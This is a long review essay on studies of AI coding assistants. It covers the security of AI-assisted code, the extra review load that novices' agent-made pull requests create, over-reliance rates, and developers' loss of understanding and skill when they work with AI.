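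Measuring flaws per line favors a tool that helps people write more code, because it ignores the total number of flaws. The students with AI produced 204 functions that compiled, containing 451 severe flaws, while the others produced 139 functions containing 290. The rates were similar, at 2.2 severe flaws per function with AI and 2.1 without, but the students with AI produced 56% more severe flaws in total. When a novice finishes more code at the same flaw rate, there are more flaws to find in review.

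Sandoval and colleagues also traced the source of the flaws in the AI users' code. Students had typed 60% of the lines themselves, and those lines contained 63% of the flaws, so the tool's code was about as flawed as their own. This may partly explain the disagreement with Perry and colleagues. Students writing C make many memory mistakes without AI, whereas the Python and JavaScript tasks depended more on knowing which library or setting was safe, and the assistant often picked an unsafe one. Perry and colleagues' only C task also showed no clear harm from using the assistant.

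Because both experiments used early versions of Codex, neither is a guide to how often a 2026 model suggests insecure code.

### Security interfaces: the 2026 experiment

Programmers rarely write their own encryption. They call ready-made code through a security interface (API), and a wrong setting can leave a working program open to attack. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional developers hired through the marketplace Freelancer, all with at least a year of Java experience. The tool was GitHub Copilot, including its chat, running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers told participants that their code would be judged on security as well as on whether it worked.

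One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server with JSSE, Java's standard interface for this. The other, harder task was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. It used Google's OAuth interface, which lets a program read someone's data with their consent but without learning their password. Each developer did one task with Copilot and the other without AI, and which task got Copilot was chosen at random. Each task was therefore done by 22 people with Copilot and 22 different people without it.

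| Outcome | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection: working code | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Encrypted connection: average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Gmail access: working code | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Gmail access: average time | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Fully secure code, either task | None | None |

Copilot doubled the success rate on the Gmail task, from 45% to 91%, and the effect remained after adjusting for the developers' backgrounds (p = 0.007). It made no clear difference to security. On the connection task, 18 people with Copilot and 19 without it wrote code that allowed outdated, breakable versions of the encryption standard. One person with Copilot and two without it wrote code that accepted any security certificate. Nobody in either group checked that the certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach, so an attacker with a valid certificate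 for another site could have posed as that server.

On the Gmail task, everyone whose code was complete enough to judge left out the same protections against forged or intercepted logins. They also stored the program's secret key unencrypted.

Because none of the programs were fully secure, that measure can't show whether Copilot made code slightly safer, slightly more dangerous or neither. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot added no security risk compared with unaided work, and that seems right when flaws are compared one by one. But Copilot raised the number of working, insecure programs from ten to twenty. This matters if nobody checks them before release, because a working program can leak users' email and an unfinished one can't.

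People with more general programming experience (p = 0.041) or earlier use of the same interface (p = 0.046) were more likely to get the Gmail program working, but neither kind of experience was clearly associated with security. Developers who had used the connection interface before seemed somewhat less likely to allow outdated encryption, but the difference was not statistically significant, and most of the flaws appeared at every level of experience. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers using AI assistants on security-relevant tasks, likewise reports that experience did not reliably predict how secure their code was. Fifteen people is too few to rule out a moderate advantage. Still, a manager should not assume that AI-assisted login code is safe because a senior developer wrote it.

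Only two of the 44 participants deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot, and both rated their own knowledge of security as high. To see what asking would have achieved, Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". On the connection task, Copilot then fixed the outdated encryption in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing check of the server's identity in 42%. On the Gmail task, it advised against storing secrets in plain files but never mentioned the missing login protections. A novice could have made the same request without knowing anything about encryption, but could not have told that the review was incomplete.

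Most participants did not realise that their code was insecure. On the Gmail task, two people with Copilot and five without it disagreed with the statement that they had solved it securely. This difference is in the same direction as the extra confidence that Perry and colleagues found, but it was not statistically significant.

### More code from newcomers, more review for the core

Experiments like these stop when the participant hands in the code. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied what happens next in open-source projects, where anyone may propose a change but a smaller group of trusted contributors decides whether to accept it. They ranked contributors by their commits in the year before Copilot appeared and called the top quarter "core". After Copilot's arrival, the least active quarter made 43.5%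 more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Rework rose by 2.4% for a given number of pull requests.

Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot, so they inferred its effect from which programming languages it supported. The preview of June 2021 officially supported five, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C++. Using a method called difference-in-differences, the researchers compared how activity changed in the two sets of languages between July 2020 and July 2022, across 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft. If rework rose by 5% in the supported languages and by 3% in the others, the estimated effect would be about 2%, assuming both would otherwise have risen by the same amount. Rework in the two sets had moved roughly in parallel during the year before the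 preview, which supports that assumption for rework.

The findings about people are less reliable. Contributors who have an unusually busy year land in the top quarter and tend to slow down afterwards, while those who have a quiet year tend to pick up. This would produce large gains at the bottom and losses at the top even if Copilot had no effect. Comparing core contributors only with core contributors in the other languages would remove most of this distortion. Xu and colleagues say they analysed each quarter of contributors separately, but the equation they print has no term that makes this comparison.

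Another difficulty is that the least active contributors, whose output rose most, seem less likely as a group than the core contributors to have had Copilot. During the first year, GitHub mostly limited the tool to its own and Microsoft's employees and to maintainers of popular projects, though some of the least active contributors were probably Microsoft staff.

The two main results for core contributors are also not equally reliable. The 6.5% rise in reviewing has a p-value of 0.086 and a 95% interval from about −1% to 14%. The 19% fall in commits is statistically clear, but the estimate for the same people's pull requests is a rise of about 7%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Core contributors may have written less code, or they may have made fewer, larger commits.

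The proposed mechanism is still plausible, because a project that receives more proposals needs more reviewing. Xu and colleagues mention that AI-written reports of supposed security flaws recently overwhelmed the volunteers behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the project ended its rewards for reporting security flaws in January 2026.

### Handing the code to another developer

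If AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, the next developer should take longer to change it. Borg and colleagues tested this in two stages in late 2024. First, 75 developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them with AI tools such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. Then 75 new developers each received one of the finished versions at random and had to extend it without AI.

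Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who inherited code written without AI took 173. The interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the experiment shows no clear effect. Average CodeHealth after the second stage also showed no clear difference, at 8.49 where the first developer had used AI and 8.44 where they had not. Tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups.

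Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second stage but had 75. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.66 and only a 17% chance of detecting a small one of d = 0.2, so they could easily have missed a modest harm or benefit to maintenance.

The conditions also favoured good code. About 95% of participants were professionals, and only versions that passed an acceptance test went on to the second stage. The experiment is therefore reassuring about competent developers whose code someone has already checked, but much less useful to a teacher whose students paste in whatever the tool produces.

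Code can also be a burden because there is so much of it, even if each line is easy to read. In the first stage, no one without AI added more than 660 lines, while four people with AI added more than 2,000. One of them added 10,788 lines to a system of about 2,500, though most of those were comments, tests and a ready-made library. The two people who added the most lines also had the highest CodeHealth scores.

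Other evidence on upkeep is mixed. Borg and colleagues describe a trial at ANZ Bank in which code written with Copilot had fewer bugs. They also describe a study by He and colleagues of 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, in which development sped up sharply but code complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers also rose substantially.

### What novices submit with coding agents

Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of novices and experts in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*. They collected 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people had made with agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin, ranked these people by commits per year since joining GitHub, and split them in half. Pull requests from the less experienced half received 4.5 times as many review comments, had a 31% lower acceptance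 rate and took 5.2 times as long to merge. They also contained 2.15 times as many commits and changed 1.5 times as many files.

Asdaque and colleagues read the 15 most heavily discussed new features from the less experienced half. In one, the programmer committed repeated changes to get a time limit right, probably because they could not reproduce the project's testing system on their own computer. In another, the code for collecting user feedback worked but did not fit the project's existing privacy rules. In both cases the code was easy to write, but the programmer lacked knowledge of the project, which an agent may not supply unless someone knows to ask for it.

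Asdaque and colleagues treat extra commits as a sign that novices submit larger changes. But programmers also add commits when they answer a reviewer's objections, so some of the apparent extra size may come from difficult reviews.

Commits per year is also a rough measure of skill. A senior engineer whose work is on a company's private servers could count as inexperienced. People with many commits are more likely to be regular members of the projects they contribute to, and members often get their changes merged with little discussion. On routine chores, the experienced half waited 0.6 days and received 0.13 comments per pull request, which suggests that their changes were barely reviewed.

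Novices may also be less careful reviewers. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports that peripheral developers were more likely than core developers to merge an agent's pull request without running checks. Counting review comments would therefore understate the problem in projects where newcomers can approve changes, because code that nobody examines gets no comments.

### Separating the effect of AI from the effect of inexperience

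Novices wrote worse code than experts long before AI tools existed. To show that AI harms novices' code more, a study needs to measure four groups: novices and experts, each with and without AI. Suppose 40% of novices' programs and 20% of experts' contain a serious flaw without AI, and AI raises those shares to 50% and 30%. A study of AI users alone would correctly find that novices do much worse, and a trial that ignored experience would correctly find that AI adds ten points, but neither would show that AI harmed the two groups equally.

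| Study | AI compared with no AI | Less experienced compared with more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Less secure code on four of five tasks | Less secure code, p = 0.059 |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Little or no increase in severe flaws per line | Not reported |
| Mousavi and colleagues | More working code, no clear change in security | Less working code, no clear difference in security |
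| Xu and colleagues | Slightly more rework | Larger rise in output, quality not compared |
| Borg and colleagues | No clear change in upkeep | No clear difference in time to change the code |
| Asdaque and colleagues | Not compared | More review comments, fewer acceptances |

None of these studies reports whether AI changes the gap in quality between novices and experts. Xu and colleagues come close because they have a comparison without AI and a split by experience. But they measured rework by project, not by author, so their data do not show that the extra rework came from newcomers' code. The early security experiments used old models, and the average harm they found is uncertain. The large gap that Asdaque and colleagues found may have been at least as large before agents.

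The evidence that novices finish more code with these tools is stronger, and no study here found that their code became reliably cleaner to offset the extra volume. A team that gives juniors an agent should therefore plan for more hours of review, even if each pull request is no worse than before.

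## Measuring whether novices trust the tool too much

How much review a novice's code needs depends partly on how many of the AI tool's mistakes the novice catches before submitting it. Perry and colleagues found that people who wrote insecure code with an AI assistant rated it as more secure than those who wrote insecure code without one, but these ratings don't show how people respond to wrong suggestions. To measure that, researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong and whether the person accepted them.

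### Two rates and a worked example

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct suggestions that they reject. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who accepts everything has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero, and someone who rejects everything has the reverse.

Suppose a novice and an expert each work through 100 small tasks. The tool makes one suggestion per task, and 80 are right and 20 are wrong. When they reject a suggestion, they try the task themselves. The novice can solve 30% of the tasks alone and the expert 85%. These numbers are invented.

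| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 3 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 15% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 15% |
| Suggestions rejected | 10 | 29 |
| Rejected tasks then solved alone | 3 | about 25 |
| Tasks correct with the tool | 79 | about 93 |
| Tasks correct without the tool | 30 | 85 |

The novice over-relies far more than the expert but still gains far more, 49 tasks compared with the expert's 8 or so. Over-reliance does the novice little harm here, because if they had rejected the 14 wrong suggestions they accepted, they would have solved only about four of those tasks themselves.

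To get the most tasks right, a person should accept a suggestion whenever it is more likely to be right than they are to solve the task alone. A novice who solves 30% of tasks alone should therefore accept code that looks about 50% likely to work, while an expert who solves 85% should reject it. Because the novice's best strategy includes accepting code that is often wrong, a high over-reliance rate does not prove bad judgement.

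However, counting correct tasks treats all failures alike. With the tool, the novice fails 21 tasks, and in 14 of them believes the wrong code is right. Without it, they would have failed 70, but they would probably have noticed most of those failures and could have asked for help. If they would have noticed all of them, and unfinished tasks do no harm, the tool stops being worth using once each piece of unnoticed wrong code does as much harm as three and a half correct tasks do good (49 extra correct tasks / 14 unnoticed failures = 3.5). That much harm is easy to imagine from wrong code in a login page, but harder to imagine from wrong code in homework.

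These rates also say nothing about lost practice, since a student who lets the tool write a perfect program has accepted nothing wrong.

### What the person would have done alone

An over-reliance rate of 70% does not show whether the tool misled the novice or merely failed to help. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by having people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then decide whether to change their answer. They calculate two measures:

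relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves.

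In the example, the novice could have solved about 6 of the 20 tasks with wrong suggestions, assuming those tasks were no harder than the rest. They accepted the wrong suggestion on about four of the six, so their relative self-reliance is 30%. They also accepted wrong code on ten other tasks, but they would have got those wrong without the tool. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The expert passes with 93 tasks correct. The novice narrowly fails, because they would have got 80 correct by accepting every suggestion unread.

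Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations of the AI's advice, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance only 30%. These people under-relied much more than they over-relied. They mostly kept their first answers, even though those were right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance to 39% and left relative self-reliance about the same. But the researchers had picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, so distrust made more sense than it would with a good coding tool. Committing to an answer first may also have made people reluctant to change it.

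People overrode wrong advice less often in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), only 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them. How often people over-rely on AI depends heavily on the task and on how convincing the AI's mistakes are.

Most of this research is also about tasks unlike programming. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured over-reliance or under-reliance directly. Twenty used lay people or online crowd workers, and 20 had participants answer before seeing the advice. Programmers using an autocomplete tool rarely reach their own answer first, because the suggestion appears while they are still thinking.

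### What students do with suggestions

The closest evidence on novice programmers comes from observing them. In April 2022, Prather, Reeves and colleagues watched 19 students who were at the end of their first programming course and had never used Copilot (*It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, 2023). Each student had 30 minutes to write part of a Minesweeper game in C++ while talking through what they were doing.

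Some students spent most of their time trying to get Copilot to generate the code they thought they needed. Others went from one suggestion to the next, accepting, adjusting and deleting code without getting closer to a solution. The researchers call the first pattern shepherding and the second drifting. Thirteen of the 19 students at least once accepted a suggestion and then deleted it right away without changing it.

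These deletions make the over-reliance rate harder to define. If researchers count a suggestion as accepted when the student presses Tab, a wrong suggestion deleted ten seconds later counts as over-reliance, even though some students may accept a suggestion only to get a proper look at it. Counting only what remains in the finished program excludes these deleted suggestions.

Participants seemed to believe that Copilot's code would always be useful and correct, and one acted for several minutes as though Copilot would also check their program for errors. Prather and colleagues suggest that students carry this belief over from homework-marking software, which is usually right. The model then behind Copilot was right about 70–80% of the time on introductory problems.

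*The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, suggests that students can still trust the tool too much after they get used to it. Its 21 students were taking a first programming course in which the professor had used Copilot and ChatGPT from the first day and often pointed out the tools' mistakes. Each student had 35 minutes to write a program that reads a list of numbers and reports whether more of them are positive or negative. They could use both tools, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen.

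Eleven students had no serious difficulties. They mostly knew what they wanted to write, and they ignored suggestions that didn't fit. The other ten struggled, but nine of them still finished. One of the ten said they used ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver" and asked it for instructions without the full answer. It replied with six steps and then the complete code. The student started on the steps, then scrolled down and copied the code, and later had to ask the researcher how a loop stops. After the student copied more code, the program passed every test. Eye tracking showed that another struggling student went straight to the code in ChatGPT's reply without looking at the explanation of what had gone wrong.

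In an earlier study that used the same problem, before these tools existed, 11 of 31 students ran out of time, and all 11 realised they could not solve it. Students in the 2024 study who were just as lost could still end up with a working program, so they did not see how little they had understood. Prather and colleagues concluded that most of the ten who struggled thought they understood more than they did, and called this an "illusion of competence".

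The researchers reached that conclusion by judgement, comparing what students said in interviews with what they had done on screen. The students did not predict a score or take an unaided test, and nobody in the study worked without AI. The recordings are still convincing evidence about individual students, but a study of 21 people at one small university cannot show how common the problem is.

The study also reports what share of Copilot's suggestions each student accepted. The published averages are 34.1% for students with difficulties and 24.5% for those without. These averages match the figures for individual students only if the one student who failed to finish is counted among those without difficulties. Moving that student to the correct group changes the averages to 32.5% and 25.1%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 18 percentage points, so the gap could be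 due to chance.

Even a clear gap in acceptance rates would not show over-reliance, because the rates cover all suggestions, right and wrong. Three of the students who did well accepted about 30% of suggestions, and each one they accepted was exactly what they needed. The student who copied ChatGPT's code accepted only 17% of Copilot's suggestions. The same problem affects a study of Copilot users by Ziegler and colleagues, which Prather and colleagues cite as finding that the least experienced users accept the most suggestions. In the worked example, the novice accepts 90 suggestions and the expert accepts 71. Most of that difference comes from wrong suggestions, which a raw acceptance rate would not show.

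### Tests built around a mistake

Researchers can study what people do with wrong output by arranging for the AI to be wrong. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4 (a 2023 model), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

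On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The researchers also set a business problem that was meant to be beyond the model. *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Business Data Solutions' summary of the study, explains that solving it required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs* that they designed the problem so that the AI would give a wrong but convincing answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

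The consultants with AI did not answer before seeing its advice, but the group without AI, 84.5% of whom were right, gives a good estimate of how they would have done alone. Only about 65% of those with AI were right, so on that estimate the AI misled at least 23% of those who would otherwise have succeeded (19.2 / 84.5). The true share is higher if the AI also helped some who would have failed alone. Relative self-reliance was therefore at most 77%, even though these were professionals working in their own field.

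An average score can hide over-reliance. If a tool is right on 95 of 100 tasks, a developer who accepts everything gets 95 right, and one who catches and fixes four of the five mistakes gets 99. Their scores are close, although their over-reliance rates are 100% and 20%. On a set of 40 tasks where the tool is wrong 20 times, the same rates would give scores of 20 and 36.

Such a test exaggerates how often people encounter mistakes. It measures what happens when the tool is wrong, but a manager also needs to know how often the tool is wrong to decide whether it does more harm than good. Frequent planted mistakes may also make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues avoided that problem by using a single task, but their result depends on how typical that task's mistake was.

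The test shows that people with relevant expertise can do worse with AI than without it. The study did not involve programmers, but a programming course could run an equivalent test by giving students a tool that sometimes returns plausible but faulty code and counting how many submit it.

### What surveys can add

*Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* surveyed 109 people between April and August 2025. Among engineers with under five years' experience, 78% rated very specific instructions as effective for prompting AI, compared with 39% of those with more than 15 years. The researchers take this to mean that juniors treat the AI "like an oracle" while seniors are more sceptical.

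The question was about a way of writing prompts, though, and a junior could find specific instructions effective because vague ones had produced bad code. Seniors might find them less effective because their tasks are harder to put into words. The gap is statistically significant, but it doesn't measure how much either group trusts the output or whether that trust is justified. Only about a fifth of the respondents were juniors, and they came from the researchers' contacts and LinkedIn.

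Respondents who distrusted AI output more tended to perceive smaller gains in speed (a correlation of −0.33). Checking unreliable output may slow people down, or people who gain little may come to distrust the tool. A survey taken at a single point in time can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

Even when people are asked directly how much they rely on AI, their answers only roughly predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Some people may not notice their own reliance. One student in the 2024 study said they had not used Copilot, although the recording showed them typing out its suggestions character by character.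 Developers in METR's first trial similarly believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

A survey can therefore show that juniors and seniors describe these tools differently, which is useful for planning training. But estimating over-reliance requires a record of which suggestions were right and which were wrong, and none of these surveys has one.

### When mistakes are rarer and harder to spot

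Newer models make fewer mistakes, so over-reliance can do less harm per task even when its rate rises. Suppose a newer model is right on 98 of the novice's 100 tasks, and the novice accepts everything. Their over-reliance rate rises from 70% to 100%, but they get 98 tasks right instead of 79 and accept 2 pieces of wrong code instead of 14.

A better tool may not reduce the total harm from misplaced trust. If the novice uses it to do seven times as much work, they end up with 14 pieces of wrong code again. Each remaining mistake may also do more damage, because a mistake that survives a stronger model and the usual tests is more likely to be discovered after release.

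Subtler mistakes also limit what careful checking can achieve. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which show no pattern. If a person cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones at all, the best they can do is accept everything when the AI is more accurate than they are, and nothing when it is less accurate. As the obvious mistakes disappear, novices become less able to tell the difference. Experts may too, but they have more ways of finding a pattern, such as knowing which parts of a system usually break.

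People may also check less when they rarely find errors. Mollick describes another experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters who used high-quality AI became careless and less skilled in their own judgement. Drawing on older research into automation, Alenezi (2026) argues in *Educating the Agentic Engineer* that automating routine work makes the supervisor's job harder, because people then have to step in only when something unfamiliar goes wrong. Neither finding comes from studies of novice programmers, though the same could happen to them.

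Over-reliance also becomes harder to measure as tools improve. To see 20 natural mistakes, a researcher needs about 100 suggestions from a tool that is right 80% of the time, but about 1,000 from one that is right 98% of the time. Researchers can plant mistakes instead, but these must be as subtle as the tool's own and may be hard to invent. Even in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found it difficult to design a realistic task that consultants would reliably do better than GPT-4.

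Coding agents make it harder to define what counts as accepting a wrong suggestion. An agent may return changes to a dozen files at once, and a novice can accept most of them, rewrite one file and never open another. Researchers could treat each fault as a separate wrong suggestion and count how many the novice leaves in place, but someone would first have to find all the faults.

Better models probably make accepting a given suggestion less risky for novices and the remaining over-reliance harder to see. A teacher who wants to know whether students check AI code will learn more from a few exercises with known faults than from the students' marks on AI-assisted work.

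## Testing what people understand after working with AI

People find faults more easily in code they understand. To measure understanding, researchers take the AI tool away when the work is finished and ask questions. Some questions cover the topic the person was meant to be learning, such as a library they will need again, and others cover the program they just handed in. Someone can do well on one kind and badly on the other, because a developer may know a library well without knowing how an agent used it in that program.

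### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well developers learned Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. All 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio before. Most were professional or freelance developers.

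After a short warm-up, participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other was to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. The instructions explained the parts of Trio they needed, and everyone could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the full solution to either task on request. Everyone was told to work as fast as possible and received a flat $150. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI, worth 27 points, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and debugging (finding and diagnosing errors).

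The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The paper reports this as 17%, but it is about 15% of the total. The effect size and p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, so the true loss could be slight or very large. The AI group was not significantly faster (p = 0.391), although all 26 people in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The quiz covered both tasks, so those four were tested on material they had practised less, which probably narrowed the gap.

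The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but their screen recordings suggest a reason for the pattern. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Some errors were just typos, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for its result. Participants without AI made more of these errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, which the quiz later tested.

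Such an experiment is hard to run online because people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. In the first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group did so, and in the next, about 25% did despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens. Without that change, they might have missed the effect. If 30% of the no-AI group had secretly used the assistant and learned as little as the AI group, the gap of 4.15 points would have shrunk to about 2.9, which is too small to be statistically significant with 52 people.

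The last pilot, with 20 people, found a much larger gap on the quiz (d = 1.7), and AI clearly saved time. Only 60% of those without AI finished both tasks, and recordings showed several of them struggling with ordinary Python, such as how to format text. The researchers added hints about Python syntax for the main study, where the time saving was no longer clear. With two such small samples, the difference may be chance, but it would also fit if the assistant saved time mainly on things people already half knew. In that case, developers who are shaky in Python itself would save more time than the main study suggests.

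### How far the Trio result reaches

The paper often discusses junior developers, but 29 of its 52 participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and only four had three years or less. The no-AI group scored higher on average at every level of experience. The study therefore shows that using AI can harm the learning of people who are new to a library, but not that juniors lose more than seniors do.

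In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a response to the paper, software engineer Sean Goedecke objects mainly to the finding on speed. He points out that half of the AI group spent much of their time retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and says that the rest were 25% faster than people without AI. In the paper, nine people retyped code, nine pasted it, four did both and four mostly wrote their own, so "half" is correct if it includes the four who did both.

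The paper supports his main point. Participants who pasted the AI's code finished fastest, and those who retyped it took about as long as people without AI. His 25% figure is less reliable because it compares people who chose a quick way of working with everyone in the other group, including slow and careful workers. Retyping also isn't the only reason the AI group saved little time, since some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. But a developer with a coding agent has nothing to retype, so this experiment is poor evidence that current tools fail to save time on unfamiliar work.

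The objection does not affect the quiz result. People who retyped the code scored about the same as people who pasted it, so typing it out neither caused the loss nor prevented it. Goedecke accepts this, and he agrees with the paper that handing the whole problem to a model means learning much less. (He also argues that faster work may teach more in total, because people get through more tasks.)

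Goedecke also questions the use of GPT-4o, because Anthropic, which funded the work, had much better models of its own. He wonders whether people with a stronger model would have run into fewer problems. They might have, but GPT-4o could already solve both tasks completely, and its users met few errors. If the other group learned about Trio by working through errors, a model that removed the remaining ones would have left its users knowing even less. A newer model might explain Trio better, which would help people who ask for explanations. Average quiz scores within the AI group ranged from 24% to 86% depending on how people used the assistant, so how people use the tool may well matter more than which model they use.

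A more serious limit is that nobody in the experiment needed Trio afterwards. Developers who expected to work with a library for the next year would have a reason to study it, with or without AI. Participants without AI had to learn some of Trio to finish, while those with AI could avoid learning it, and a flat fee for fast work encouraged them to do so.

### Remembering one's own program

A quiz about a library is a weak measure of how well people know the code they have submitted. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested that knowledge at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, on computer science students who were taking or had just finished their first programming course. The students had 30 minutes to complete three short programs in C. Of the 55 in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.5, and 26 could use Google with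 its AI features switched off. Afterwards, without seeing their code, they answered ten questions about the tasks, some on general programming ideas and others on details of the programs they had submitted. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

| Outcome | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
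| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

A teacher who marked only the code would have misjudged which of these two groups remembered more. Both recall gaps are statistically significant but imprecise. The interval for the gap straight afterwards is about 3 to 21 percentage points.

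The gap between the groups was already there on the first quiz and had barely changed by the second, 48 hours later. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less in the first place. But the experiment is a weak test of forgetting, because taking the first quiz may have helped both groups remember the material. Soderstrom and Bjork's review found that trying to recall something helps people remember it. Without the first quiz, the scores after 48 hours might have been lower and the gap between them different.

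For one question, students had to write down any line of the code they had submitted. Right after submitting it, 85% of those with web search could do this accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. Two days later, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not produce even part of a line, compared with one of the 26 others.

Someone can forget every line of a program and still understand how it works, so recall is only a rough measure of understanding. Students without AI also looked at the code for 50% longer, and they may have remembered more because of the extra time or because they thought harder. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for time, since the tool itself caused much of the difference. That is right for measuring the tool's total effect, but it leaves open whether a student who spent the eight minutes saved by AI on reading the code would have caught up.

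The loss also appears with coding agents, although the evidence comes from comparing an agent with a weaker AI tool. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that could not see their files and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The researchers did not tell the students that they would be asked questions about the code afterwards.

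Agent users built more accurate pages in less time but scored much lower on the questions, with an effect size above 0.8. They were worse at recognising which pieces of code were in their own files and at saying what a given piece was for. There was no clear gap on one of the four question types, which asked how the page would behave if someone changed a line.

All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own page, this time with only the limited chatbot. Agent users did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues argue that poor understanding held agent users back, because they started with better code and did worse than chatbot users whose first version was equally accurate. But that comparison can mislead, because a student who built an accurate page with little help is probably a stronger programmer than one whose agent built it. The researchers adjusted for scores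 on a short web programming test, which removes some of this difference but probably not all. Managers can conclude that people who understand an agent's code poorly can still make small additions to it, at least when the code is good.

### Cognitive debt

The harm from not understanding a program depends on what happens to it next. If someone runs it once and deletes it, there may be none. Cognitive debt is the gap between how well people understand their software and how well they need to understand it for later work. The name follows "technical debt", but either can occur without the other. A program can be clean and well tested even if the person responsible for it doesn't understand it at all. Some researchers use "cognitive debt" more loosely, for a decline in people's mental effort or for a whole team losing track of how its system works.

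Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the possible effects of such a debt. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each wrote one short program by hand and another with a chat assistant based on Qwen3-32B, a small model that the researchers ran on their own computers. For a third program, they read only the description. The researchers randomly assigned the tasks to these three approaches. They then changed details in all three programs, for example by turning a plus into a minus or reversing a condition, and asked participants to find the changes. The third program had been written in advance, and participants had not seen it before.

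| | Own code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

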